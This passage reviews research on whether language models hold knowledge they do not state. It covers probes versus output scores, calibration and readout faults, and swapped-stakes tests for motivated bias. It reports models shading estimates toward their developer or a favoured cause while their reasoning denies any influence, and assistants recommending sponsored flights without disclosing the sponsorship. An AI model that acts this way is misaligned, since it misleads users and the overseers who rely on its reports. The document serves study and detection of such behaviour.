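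Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the kind of distinction the firm would need. He used the autoencoder's own reconstruction model as the judge, which should be more favourable than using a human reader. The judge matched descriptions to the right conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent description with a single false claim, it picked the true one only 60.2% of the time, about 1.5 standard errors above chance. A description of the adviser's activations might therefore show that the adviser is assessing a foundry's credit risk, but be little help in deciding whether its estimate is 5% or 20%.

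## Gaps that come from a faulty readout

Suppose a probe reads a 20% risk of default and the adviser states 5%. The firm may conclude that the adviser is withholding something, but that follows only if five things are true:

- The probe responds to default risk, and not to something that merely went along with it in the training cases.
- The information is the adviser's own, and not something a simple classifier could extract from the same documents.
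- The probe and the adviser really disagree, and neither is just unsure.
- The information is missing from the adviser's output, including the scores behind its answer and the answers it would give to better questions.
- Whatever keeps the information out of the answer depends on somebody's interest, and is not a fault that would occur whoever stood to gain.

Researchers have challenged all five assumptions. Many of the challenges concern the readout, the part of a model's computation that turns what it represents into an answer. A faulty readout can produce a large gap even in a model with no incentive to hide anything.

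### Three kinds of disagreement

Some early studies described gaps between probes and answers as lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, checked how confident each side was when the two disagreed. They gave two-choice questions to GPT2-XL and GPT-J, open models from 2019 and 2021, and sorted the disagreements into three kinds:

- In confabulation, the model confidently gives a wrong answer while the probe is unsure. An adviser might be 95% sure that a supplier is safe when the probe reads 55%.
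- In "deception", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. Liu and colleagues took the word from earlier work and say that they don't mean to imply any intention.
- In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the model does better on others.

The table gives their accuracy figures for GPT-J. The last column is for a weighted average of the model's probabilities and the probe's.

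| Questions | Model's answers | Probe | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General yes-or-no questions | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Science exam questions | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| True and false factual claims | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

On the first two sets, confident contradictions were rare, and the model was right and the probe wrong almost as often as the reverse. Only the factual claims produced many cases of "deception", and the probe also made many errors there. Averaging helped noticeably on the science questions, which means the model's answers contained information the probe had missed.

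Liu and colleagues concluded that probes often do better than a model's stated answers because they are better calibrated on uncertain questions, not because they capture more knowledge. This undermines the assumption that a gap between the adviser and the probe is a real disagreement. If the adviser gives 95% and the probe reads 55%, the lower figure may only reflect the difficulty of the case.

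The probes had also had more training on the task than the models, as in Yuchi and colleagues' number comparisons. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, the model's own answers were more accurate than the probe's by 6.9 percentage points on the science questions and 4.0 on the factual claims, although the probe was still 1.7 points more accurate on the general questions.

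### Facts a model can rank but not produce

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made the strongest case that models have knowledge missing from their output. They asked three open models about 1,700 factual questions each, such as who wrote a book or which company makes a vehicle. For every question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if the model had never produced it. They then measured knowledge as

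$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer}}$$

The value of *K* depends on how one scores the answers. Three of the scores used only the model's output probabilities. The best of these was the probability that the model would call an answer true when shown it. The fourth score came from a linear probe.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. The candidate answers from Gemma 2 9B, one of the three models, included two correct ones ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones, which gives eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Ranking the answers by how likely the model was to write them put "BMW" first and placed the correct answer higher in only three of the eight pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true did so in five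 pairs, and the probe did so in all eight.

The relative gap is the probe's *K* minus the best output-based *K*, divided by the best output-based *K*. For the Volvo question, it is (1 − 0.625)/0.625, or 60%. The average over the whole study was 40%, equivalent to a rise in *K* from 0.50 to 0.70. The average was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

This is better evidence than a comparison of accuracies, because *K* depends only on the order of the answers. A model that leans towards "true" for every candidate would still get a *K* of 1 if it leaned slightly more towards the correct ones. But the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while the output-based scores were not trained. Gekhman and colleagues also define hidden knowledge as an internal score beating every possible output-based score, but they could try only three, and another might have narrowed the gap.

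In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. This is probably not withholding, since nobody would benefit from hiding a fact such as which company makes a bus.

A more likely explanation is that the models cannot always recall what they have stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this without looking inside any model. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95 to 98% of 2,150 facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall 25 to 33% of the facts when asked about them in different ways. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right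 prompt may draw out knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals.

An adviser could fail in the same way. It might have read that the supplier guarantees a sister company's loans but not use this fact when asked about default. The firm could get the information by asking which loans the supplier has guaranteed. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gives a smaller hint, only the first token of the correct answer. As a control, it tries the first tokens of wrong answers that were equally likely beforehand.

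### A model that always answers yes

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Of the 1,200 conclusions, 600 were valid. The other 600 each differed from a valid one by a single edit, usually one that reversed its meaning. The model answered "YES" every time, so it was right exactly half the time and its answers gave no information about which conclusions were valid. It also answered "YES" to another 503 invalid conclusions that the researchers had generated by fixed rules.

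A logistic probe on the model's activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The arguments came in 30 logical structures, and the researchers always tested the probe on a structure excluded from its training. Someone who saw only the model's answers and the probe's results might think that the model identified the invalid arguments internally but did not report them.

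But the logit margin, the "YES" score minus the "NO" score, had an AUROC of 0.887 without any training, so most of the information had reached the model's output. It didn't show up in the answers because every margin was above zero, so every answer was "YES". The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

The same thing could happen with suppliers. Suppose the adviser's margins for "Yes, this supplier is safe" are 3.6 and 3.2 for two suppliers that survive, and 2.8 and 2.3 for two that default. With a threshold of 0, the adviser calls all four safe, even though it ranks both survivors above both defaulters. Raising the threshold to 3 makes all four answers right.

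Villuri and colleagues fitted one such threshold, again testing it only on structures they had not used to fit it. The threshold was about 2.93 and raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. A margin of 2.93 corresponds to a 95% probability of "YES", so on this prompt a "95%" from the model meant roughly even odds. The correction Burns and colleagues used, which makes half the answers "YES", worked equally well.

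Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. Accuracy rose to 81.4%, and the average margin fell from 4.64 to 0.01 standard deviations above zero, while the ranking of the conclusions stayed similar. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90.2%, so reasoning probably did more than move the threshold.

To see whether thresholds explain failures more generally, the researchers varied the wording, the answer words and the order of the options for five models. Across 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93). When the average margin was more than about two standard deviations from zero, the answers were no better than chance. Ranking quality varied much less.

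Larger models in the same family had better thresholds, and the probe's advantage nearly disappeared. The table gives the results by model size, in billions of parameters, with the advantage calculated before rounding.

| | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when forced to choose "YES" or "NO" | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
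| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The probe's remaining advantage is small but probably real. The 4-billion-parameter model got 82 conclusions wrong when it answered freely, and the probe was right on 63% of them. The 8-billion-parameter model's free answers contained neither "YES" nor "NO" in 113 of 1,200 cases, which cut its accuracy to 84.8%. Comparing its free answers with a probe would show a gap that came mostly from the missing "YES" or "NO".

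These results challenge the assumption that the information is missing from the output. They are also evidence against a motive to please people, because the smallest model leaned heavily towards "YES" even before post-training, when it had not yet been rewarded for pleasing anyone.

Villuri and colleagues go further and say that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. That seems too broad, because Gekhman and colleagues compared their probe with output scores and still found a gap, in models about the same size as the largest one in Villuri's study. Checking an argument whose premises are in the prompt may be a different problem from recalling an obscure fact, and an adviser has to do some of both.

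### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers contain no information, comparing the margin with a probe can help to show why. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases:

| Diagnosis | Margin's ranking | Probe's ranking | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Good | Good | Moving the threshold |
| Concealed | Near chance | Good | Reading or editing the activations |
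| Absent | Poor | Poor | Neither |

"Concealed" here means that the answer depends on one direction in the model's activations while the information lies along another. This could happen without any reason for hiding the information. The smallest model was mostly miscalibrated, and its probe's advantage of 0.076 over the margin measures the concealed part.

These diagnoses mean little unless the probe measures validity, and it might instead be detecting that invalid conclusions sound odd. To check, the researchers also fitted probes on prompts without the premises. Those probes still reached an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the premises were included, so much of the signal came from the conclusion alone. The premises mattered most when an invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one but swapped who did what to whom. For those conclusions, the AUROC was 0.592 without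 the premises and 0.915 with them.

A second task removed all such clues. An ant follows instructions such as "move 3 units left", and the model has to answer whether a stated final position is correct. The wrong positions were all correct answers to other puzzles, so the position alone didn't reveal whether it was correct, and a probe that saw only the position scored exactly 0.500. The smallest model again answered "YES" every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, and the researchers classed the knowledge as absent. On paths of two or three moves, the scores were 0.587 and 0.704. The probe therefore didn't find hidden knowledge in every case, but on the short paths its advantage over the margin was larger than on the logic task.

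In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) found a much larger difference between internal and output signals. They gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced an earlier result with a wrong one. Probes detected the error with an AUROC above 0.98, while six measures of uncertainty in the models' output stayed below 0.70. Those measures capture general uncertainty, though, so a margin on a direct question about the error might have done better. The same probes were nearly useless for predicting whether the final answer would be wrong.

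*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025) is also mainly about concealment. The researchers trained one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The two probes' directions differed more in later layers, and editing the activations to bring the two into line made the models more accurate. However, the first probe's advantage over the models' answers varied widely between benchmarks. It was about 20 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but almost zero on science and technology questions.

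### Signals that need no access to the model

A probe may do well on a benchmark because the right answers are worded differently from the wrong ones. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six features of an answer's wording, such as its length and number of negations. Without access to the question, the classifier still distinguished right from wrong answers 68.9% of the time on a two-choice version of TruthfulQA. On another benchmark, HaluEval QA, its AUROC was 0.973, mainly because the wrong answers averaged 11.2 words and the right ones 2.3.

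This may account for some of the gap that Park and colleagues found on TruthfulQA, since their probe could learn such patterns from labelled examples. They used a four-choice version, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Their results on questions about age and religion raise a similar doubt. The right answer to about half of those questions was "undetermined", but Llama chose it only 13 to 27% of the time, while the probes chose it 38 to 51%. The probes may have picked up more information about each case, or they may have learned how often "undetermined" is right.

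The problem is worse when models write answers in their own words. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions instead of checking them, and had two other language models judge the results. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a classifier using ten visible features, such as length and completeness, had an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The classifier did well because most wrong answers were fragments or half-finished conclusions, which are easy to spot.

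Automatic labels can create a signal too. When the researchers counted an answer as correct if it contained the right keywords, the probe scored 0.856 and the visible features scored 0.870. But keyword overlap is a feature of the wording, so both were partly predicting the labelling rule. The probe's apparent success also carried over to new logical structures, and people often take that kind of transfer as a sign that a probe has found something real.

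Whether a probe adds anything thus depends on what it is compared with. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe for whether models were relying on shortcuts in physics questions beat a classifier based on the words of the text by 0.11, but beat a simple measure of how spread out the model's output probabilities were by only 0.033 (confidence interval −0.074 to 0.141). *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations improved predictions of whether an answer was correct by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt. The improvement was larger, 7.4 points, for predicting whether a model would refuse to answer or make something up. That makes sense because the model determines whether it refuses, while correctness also depends on the facts.

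Even a signal that comes from activations may not be specific to one model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used the activations of one model reading a question to predict whether a different model would answer it correctly. On full test sets, this worked about as well as using the second model's own activations. One reason is that the models were right or wrong together on 75 to 80% of questions. Where they differed, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics.

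In the firm's case, a second model's activations might predict the supplier's default as well as the adviser's do. The probe's accuracy would then no longer be evidence that the adviser had made the estimate itself, though it could still have done so, since both models could have computed it.

A probe may also track what the model is supposed to say, as many did in von Klinski and colleagues' tests. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained a model to report a secret number, 0 or 1, truthfully to allies and falsely to rivals. A probe fitted only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, which means its readings were almost perfectly backwards. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. The model therefore still contained the true number when it lied, although the first result alone would suggest that it had lost or disguised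 it.

### A shifted threshold is still a bias

Suppose the adviser ranks suppliers well but its threshold for recommending them is too low. It isn't withholding anything, yet the firm still signs contracts that it should have turned down. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements, separates the two issues. Let *H* be the share of safe suppliers that the adviser recommends and *F* the share of defaulting suppliers that it recommends. Then

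$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H)+z(F)\right]$$

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) = 0. Sensitivity, *d*′, is how well the adviser separates the two groups. The criterion, *c*, is how far it leans, with negative values meaning that it recommends too readily.

An adviser that recommends 69% of safe suppliers and 31% of defaulting ones has a sensitivity of 1 and a criterion of 0. An adviser that recommends 93% of safe suppliers and 69% of defaulting ones has the same sensitivity but a criterion of −1. Suppose 10 of 100 suppliers would default and, as before, each contract saves $100,000 if the supplier is safe and loses $900,000 if it defaults. The firm earns about $3.4 million by following the first adviser and about $2.2 million by following the second. The shift in criterion costs the firm $1.3 million (calculated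 before rounding), whatever caused it.

A shifted threshold does call for a different remedy. A firm should stop trusting an adviser on a supplier it has been trained to favour, but it can correct a shifted threshold and keep using the adviser. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, showed that a threshold can also be corrected inside a model. They asked 44 open models whether it was wise to use a tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. Most of the models whose threshold they could measure well said "Yes" too rarely, the opposite of the logic model's fault. The researchers moved the threshold by adding a fixed pattern to the activations, then made the change permanent by training models to imitate their altered copies. Sensitivity did not change significantly.

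The right correction depends on both the model and the prompt. Dong and colleagues found that pushing models towards action made them more accurate if they had been too cautious, and less accurate if they had been too ready to act. Two versions of Mistral-Small-24B had opposite biases, despite having the same number of parameters. Villuri and colleagues found that a threshold fitted for one wording often worked poorly for another, so a firm would have to estimate it again whenever it changed its question.

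Some of what looks like a threshold on the evidence is only a preference for a particular word. Dong and colleagues also asked whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" meant going ahead. Four of the 16 models had leaned towards caution mainly because they preferred the word "No", while the other 12 stayed cautious with both wordings. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) ran a similar test on ten frontier models, also varying the order of the options, and found that the largest apparent biases came almost entirely from wording and layout. The firm should therefore ask the question both ways and swap the order of the options.

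A misplaced threshold cannot explain scores that rank cases in reverse. Adding the same amount to every margin leaves their order unchanged, so if risky suppliers get higher "safe" scores than sound ones, they still will after any shift. Laubrock (2026) makes this objection to the threshold account in *Represented but misread*, after finding such reversals in models judging whether a text was written by AI. Villuri and colleagues also found a reversal when they replaced "YES" and "NO" with arbitrary letters. With one order of the options, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, meaning that it ranked nearly every pair backwards, and correcting the threshold left accuracy at about 50%. The change of letters caused this reversal, which could be mistaken for systematic lying.

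### What a claimed gap has to beat

Before the firm treats a gap as withheld knowledge, it should check whether simpler methods can match the probe. It needs a set of past suppliers with known outcomes, including cases where the expected answer differs from the true one. It should train all the methods on the same suppliers and give them the same test on other suppliers.

1. **The documents alone.** Train a simple classifier on features such as debt, industry, the tone of the press coverage and the length of the accounts. If the adviser has already written something, include features of its wording. If this does as well as the probe, the probe's success is no evidence of anything inside the adviser.
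2. **Another model's activations.** Fit the same kind of probe on a different model reading the same documents, and compare the two on suppliers where the models' own answers differ.
3. **The adviser's own scores, corrected.** A stated risk of 5% has log-odds of −2.94, and the probe's 20% has log-odds of −1.39. If the adviser's log-odds are about 1.55 too low for past suppliers in general, correcting them turns its 5% into 20%, and there is no gap left to explain. If its ranking is reversed, the correction has to reverse it too.
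4. **Better questions.** Ask the question both ways round, give worked examples, let the adviser reason, and ask it whether a 20% risk would be a fair estimate. If one of these produces the missing information, the original question was at fault.
5. **The adviser after practice.** Fine-tune a copy on the labelled suppliers and see whether its answers catch up with the probe. If they do, the original may have lacked practice at turning what it represents into an answer.

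The probe should beat the best of these by more than chance would explain. If some suppliers are similar, the firm should calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole groups of them, as Villuri and colleagues did with their logical structures, because 50 near-identical foundries are not 50 independent tests. The firm should also look at the individual disagreements, because if most of the probe's advantage comes from cases where it reads close to 50%, the probe is mainly detecting uncertainty.

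A probe that passes has found information in the adviser's activations that none of these methods could get from its output. The readout could still be missing that information regardless of who benefits, so the firm can say the adviser withheld it only if the gap changes with who stands to gain.

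## Testing whether the gap follows an interest

The firm can test whether the adviser's answer depends on its developer's financial interest by asking the same question in two separate conversations. In the first, the firm tells the adviser that its developer earns a commission if the firm signs with this supplier. In the second, the developer earns the same commission if the firm signs with a rival foundry. Nothing else changes. If the adviser puts the supplier's default risk at 5% in the first conversation and 20% in the second, changing which contract earns the commission has moved its answer by 15 percentage points.

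This method, called swapped stakes, requires neither the right answer nor any access to the model's internals. If *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub> are the two stated risks and *t* is the true one, then

$$(s_A - t) - (s_B - t) = s_A - s_B$$

Subtracting one answer from the other cancels the true value, along with any fault that affects both answers equally, such as a misplaced threshold or a preference for the word "No". This also means the test can't detect shared errors, so an adviser that understates every supplier's risk by 10 points will pass. The firm can add a third version with no commission to see which of the two answers moved, but that still won't show which is closer to the truth.

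The test also requires that knowing who gains gives the adviser no evidence about the answer. A commission suits the test better than an investment, because a supplier with a rich investor might really be less likely to default. Since a model's answers vary from run to run, the firm has to ask each version of the question many times and compare the averages.

### The donation bet

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) describes several tests of this kind. The most artificial uses nine questions whose answers nobody can easily check, such as how many spots there are on all living giraffes. The researchers first asked each question with nothing at stake and took the model's median answer as a threshold. They then asked again for the most accurate estimate, adding a note from the user that described a bet with a friend. Under the bet, the user and the friend will donate to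 a good cause if the estimate exceeds the threshold, and to a bad one otherwise. A second version of the note swaps the causes.

If the bet doesn't affect a model's estimates, about half of them should favour the good cause. The bias score is 2(*p* − 0.5), where *p* is the actual share that do, averaged over both versions. It is 0 when half the estimates favour the good cause and 1 when all of them do. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, so around 90% of their estimates favoured the good cause. GPT-5.6 had the lowest score of the frontier models, 0.16, which corresponds to 58%.

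One objection is that the model may just be giving the answer the user has practically asked for. Betley and colleagues tried a version in which the estimate decides only whether the user or the friend picks the charity. Claude models still favoured letting the user pick, though less strongly, so a tendency to please the user probably explains part of the Claude result. GPT showed no bias in that version. The bias was at or near its highest when an estimate on the wrong side would make the two friends run 200 metres naked.

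A low score is hard to interpret, because a model with no preference about the outcome has nothing to bias its recommendations. The researchers also developed most of their tests on Claude models, so comparisons between different companies' models are somewhat unfair to Claude.

The researchers then used another language model to check whether each model's reasoning disclosed the influence. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6, an open model, often wrote that they were aiming for the good side. Claude models often wrote that they would ignore the bet and give an honest number. A single answer can't prove such a statement false, so the researchers looked at the totals. They attributed as much of the bias as they could to answers that admitted the influence, then to answers that at least mentioned the possibility. For Claude models, a large share was still left over, so some of the answers that denied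 any influence must have been biased. The researchers had only summaries of the reasoning for most closed models, but they examined the full reasoning of Opus 4.8 and found no admissions.

### Favouring the developer

The other tests are closer to the firm's concern. In one, a user who is thinking of investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. A lower probability makes the investment look better. The table shows the model's answer when the company was its own developer minus its average answer for five other companies, in percentage points. Each of the three columns is a different wording of the question, with 1,000 answers per company.

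| Model | Plain | Formal | Casual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −5.0 | −8.1 | −6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −3.4 | −1.1 | −4.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.1 | −3.5 | −3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | +1.0 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.6 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +1.7 | +1.3 | +0.5 |

With so many answers, each figure is precise for its own wording, but users could phrase the question in many other ways. If we treat these three wordings as a sample of all possible wordings, the 95% interval runs from about −10 to −3 points for Opus 4.7 and from about −8 to +2 for Opus 4.8. Twenty wordings with 50 answers each would have cost less and been more informative.

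The companies also differ in ways unrelated to who made the model. In a reanalysis of the released answers, Gemini too gave its lowest probability when the company was Anthropic, Claude's developer. Some of Claude's shift may therefore reflect associations with Anthropic that are common across models.

Results from a second question make that explanation less likely. The user quotes a sceptic's post, which tags one AI company, and asks how likely it is that any company will reach artificial general intelligence through language models by 2035. The tag is irrelevant to the question, but Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3 points higher when the tag named Anthropic, and Opus 4.8 behaved similarly. Their reasoning almost never mentioned a possible bias. On the bubble question, Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest, but they rarely said whether it had affected the number.

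Bias can also enter advice that contains no number. In the job-offer test, a research engineer with interesting work has been offered a better-paid but duller job, and asks only for relevant research papers with short summaries. One paper argues that employees can reshape a dull job into a more meaningful one. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper were also more favourable to leaving the current job when the offer came from Anthropic (60 against 53 on a 100-point scale). It mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about 55% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, and in about 6% when Anthropic was the current employer. Most other models mentioned one in less than 1% of answers.

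In the last of these tests, coding agents read a file of questions and picked the best of four answers to each. One model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them at random to four different models, so a fair judge would pick each label 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code picked "Claude Opus 3" 37% of the time and "GPT-4o" 26%. OpenAI's agent, Codex, favoured "GPT-4o" over "Claude Opus 3" on general questions but not on proofs. Neither agent told the user that it had used the labels. Asking for a fair assessment removed the bias only in Claude Code, but telling the agents to load only the questions and answers removed it in both. The firm can likewise leave out of the documents anything about who gains.

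Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, used a design that deals better with differences between companies. They had 21 models from seven developers discuss 206 negative news stories about those developers, and scored how favourable each response was. Since models from every developer discussed the same stories, a less serious scandal should get more favourable responses from all of them. They found strong evidence that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treat their own maker more favourably, and no such evidence for Alibaba, Meta or Google. The effect for xAI was 0.15, on a scale where 1 means praising its own maker and condemning everyone else in every response. OpenAI's models had shown no bias on the bubble question, so finding no bias on one test doesn't rule it out on another.

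### When the operator has an interest

In these tests, the preference apparently came from the model's training, but it can also come from the business that deploys the model. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt suggested, but did not require, that they give priority to certain sponsoring airlines. The user then asked for a recommendation between two flights, and the sponsor's flight cost nearly twice as much as the other. The researchers drew the sponsors at random in each trial, which keeps a model's preference for one airline from distorting the result.

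Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. Reasoning widened that difference, mainly by increasing sponsored recommendations to users who seemed well off.

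In another experiment, the user asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. When the models brought up a sponsored alternative anyway, they failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average, and Claude 4.5 Opus failed to disclose it 98% of the time. Yet the researchers detected no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers. As with the vacuum cleaner advice in the marketplace experiment, checking only the factual claims against internal estimates would probably have missed the problem.

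Given the instruction, these results are less surprising than a model's unprompted loyalty to its developer. But a reliable remedy still isn't easy to find. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to act only in the customer's interest, both models usually recommended the sponsored flight more often than before.

### Combining the two measures

Swapped stakes show that an interest moved the advice, but not whether it also moved the adviser's internal estimate. For that, the firm needs a reading of the estimate in both conversations, *m*<sub>A</sub> and *m*<sub>B</sub>. It can then subtract one reporting gap from the other:

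$$(s_A - m_A) - (s_B - m_B) = (s_A - s_B) - (m_A - m_B)$$

The right-hand side is the shift in the advice minus the shift in the estimate. Suppose the commission depends on this supplier in conversation A and on the rival in conversation B. The table shows three possible outcomes.

| | Stated risk, A and B | Internal estimate, A and B | Gap, A and B | Shift in advice | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
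| Only the statement moves | 5%, 20% | 20%, 20% | −15, 0 | −15 | −15 |
| Both move | 5%, 20% | 5%, 20% | 0, 0 | −15 | 0 |
| Neither moves | 5%, 5% | 20%, 20% | −15, −15 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the adviser's internal estimate is 20% whoever pays, but its stated estimate is 5% when its developer stands to gain. People usually mean this pattern when they talk about a model hiding what it knows.

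In the second row, the commission changes the estimate itself. The adviser reports its estimate exactly in both conversations, but the firm gets the same bad advice as in the first row. Evans and colleagues' "strategic delusion" would look like this if the delusion depended on who gains.

The 15-point gap in the third row doesn't depend on the commission, so it isn't evidence that the adviser favours anybody. A faulty readout or a tendency to reassure everyone could produce it.

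In real cases, an interest will often change both the model's estimate and how it reports that estimate. If the advice shifts by 15 points and the estimate by 9, the remaining 6 points are a change in reporting. The firm should look at both shifts, because the change in the gap alone would make this adviser seem much less biased than it is.

Subtracting one gap from the other removes any constant error in the probe, which a single gap would include, but it also adds noise. If one gap scatters by 20 points around its true value, the difference between two independent gaps scatters by about 28, and an average over 100 suppliers is uncertain by 2.8 points instead of 2. A bias the size of the one in Opus 4.8's bubble forecasts would be barely detectable. The commission must also not affect the probe's reading directly. It helps to mention a commission in both conversations and change only who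 receives it.

### When the estimate moves too

The reasoning that Betley and colleagues published suggests that the case in the second row can occur in practice. In one example, Opus 4.6 had to estimate the number of giraffe spots, and an answer below 40 million would send money to the good cause. According to the summary of its reasoning, it began with 450 spots per giraffe and a total of 54 million. It then lowered the total to 52.6 million, 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million, which it gave as its answer. It had described 48 million as its honest answer regardless of how the question was framed.

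The full reasoning of Opus 4.8 contains a similar case in the other direction. With 250 spots per giraffe, its total was 29.25 million, just under the 30 million it had to exceed for the good cause. After writing that this was close, the model raised the count to 300 spots and answered 35 million. On average across all nine questions, Opus 4.7's estimates rose during the reasoning when a high answer was good and fell when a low answer was good.

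No single step in these examples is absurd, since nobody knows how many spots a giraffe has. The bias may lie mostly in when the model stops. Models tended to reason for longer when their first estimate was on the bad side, as a person might recheck only the sums that come out badly. An adviser could do the same with the supplier. It might start with a risk of 20%, reconsider the order book and then the guarantee, and stop once the risk is low enough to recommend signing. A probe on the activations just before the answer might then find 5%, the same as the stated risk.

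The firm should therefore read the estimate both before and after the adviser reasons. Reasoning can legitimately change an estimate, but if the estimate starts at 20% in both conversations and ends at 5% in one and 20% in the other, the commission probably took effect during the reasoning.

All this assumes that the internal estimate follows the written one, but it may not. Opus 4.6's activations could still have encoded 54 million when it wrote 36 million, which would put it in the first row. Betley and colleagues cannot tell whether this happened, because they studied only behaviour and did not read any activations. The same is true of Wu and colleagues and of Finke and Casper.

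Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) come closest to the missing experiment in *Catching rationalization in the act*. They gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. They labelled a model's reasoning "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, and "aligned" if it would have chosen that option anyway. They then trained probes to predict these labels, leaving out cases where the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Probes applied to the activations before the reasoning began did about as well as another language model, GPT-5 nano, given the entire reasoning. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better.

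Activations can reveal an influence that the reasoning leaves out, sometimes before the model has written anything. But the influence in this case was a hint rather than an interest, and a hint such as an expert's opinion is reasonable evidence for an answer. The probes also predicted whether the answer had switched, rather than what the model thought the right answer was, so they would flag both of the first two rows of the table. Telling those rows apart requires a probe that reads the model's estimate of the right answer under both sets of stakes.

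### Finding the influence in a single answer

Even a large average bias doesn't show whether it affected the one answer the firm received. Betley and colleagues treat a model's answers as a mixture of steered answers, which always land on the favoured side, and answers that don't depend on the stakes. If the bias is *b*, the chance that an answer on the favoured side was steered is 2*b*/(1 + *b*). That is 89% for a bias of 0.8 but only 28% for GPT-5.6's bias of 0.16, so most of GPT-5.6's answers on the favoured side would have been there without the bias.

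Resampling from partial reasoning comes closer to testing the individual case. Researchers cut the reasoning off partway and let the model continue it many times under the original prompt, a prompt with the stakes swapped, and one with no stakes. If swapping the stakes still changes the continuations' conclusions, the interest is still influencing the model. If swapping no longer changes them, but the continuations lean towards the favoured side even with no stakes in the prompt, the text already written is causing the lean.

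An experiment with Qwen3.5, an open model, applied this test to 250 answers from the donation bet. Swapping the causes before any reasoning produced a bias of 0.62. Swapping them a fifth of the way through produced a bias of 0.26. By then, the text already written accounted for most of the original bias, usually before it contained any estimate of the total. In one case, the model was still working out the size of a crocheted shawl. From that point, 22 of 25 continuations ended above the threshold under the original bet, compared with 8 of 25 with the causes swapped and 19 of 24 with no bet. For the firm, the first few paragraphs of a suspicious adviser's answer may therefore matter more than the final calculation.

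The same experiment gives some evidence against deliberate concealment. Answers whose reasoning denied any influence leaned slightly less towards the good cause than answers whose reasoning admitted it. If the model were hiding the influence, the denials should have been concentrated in the steered answers.

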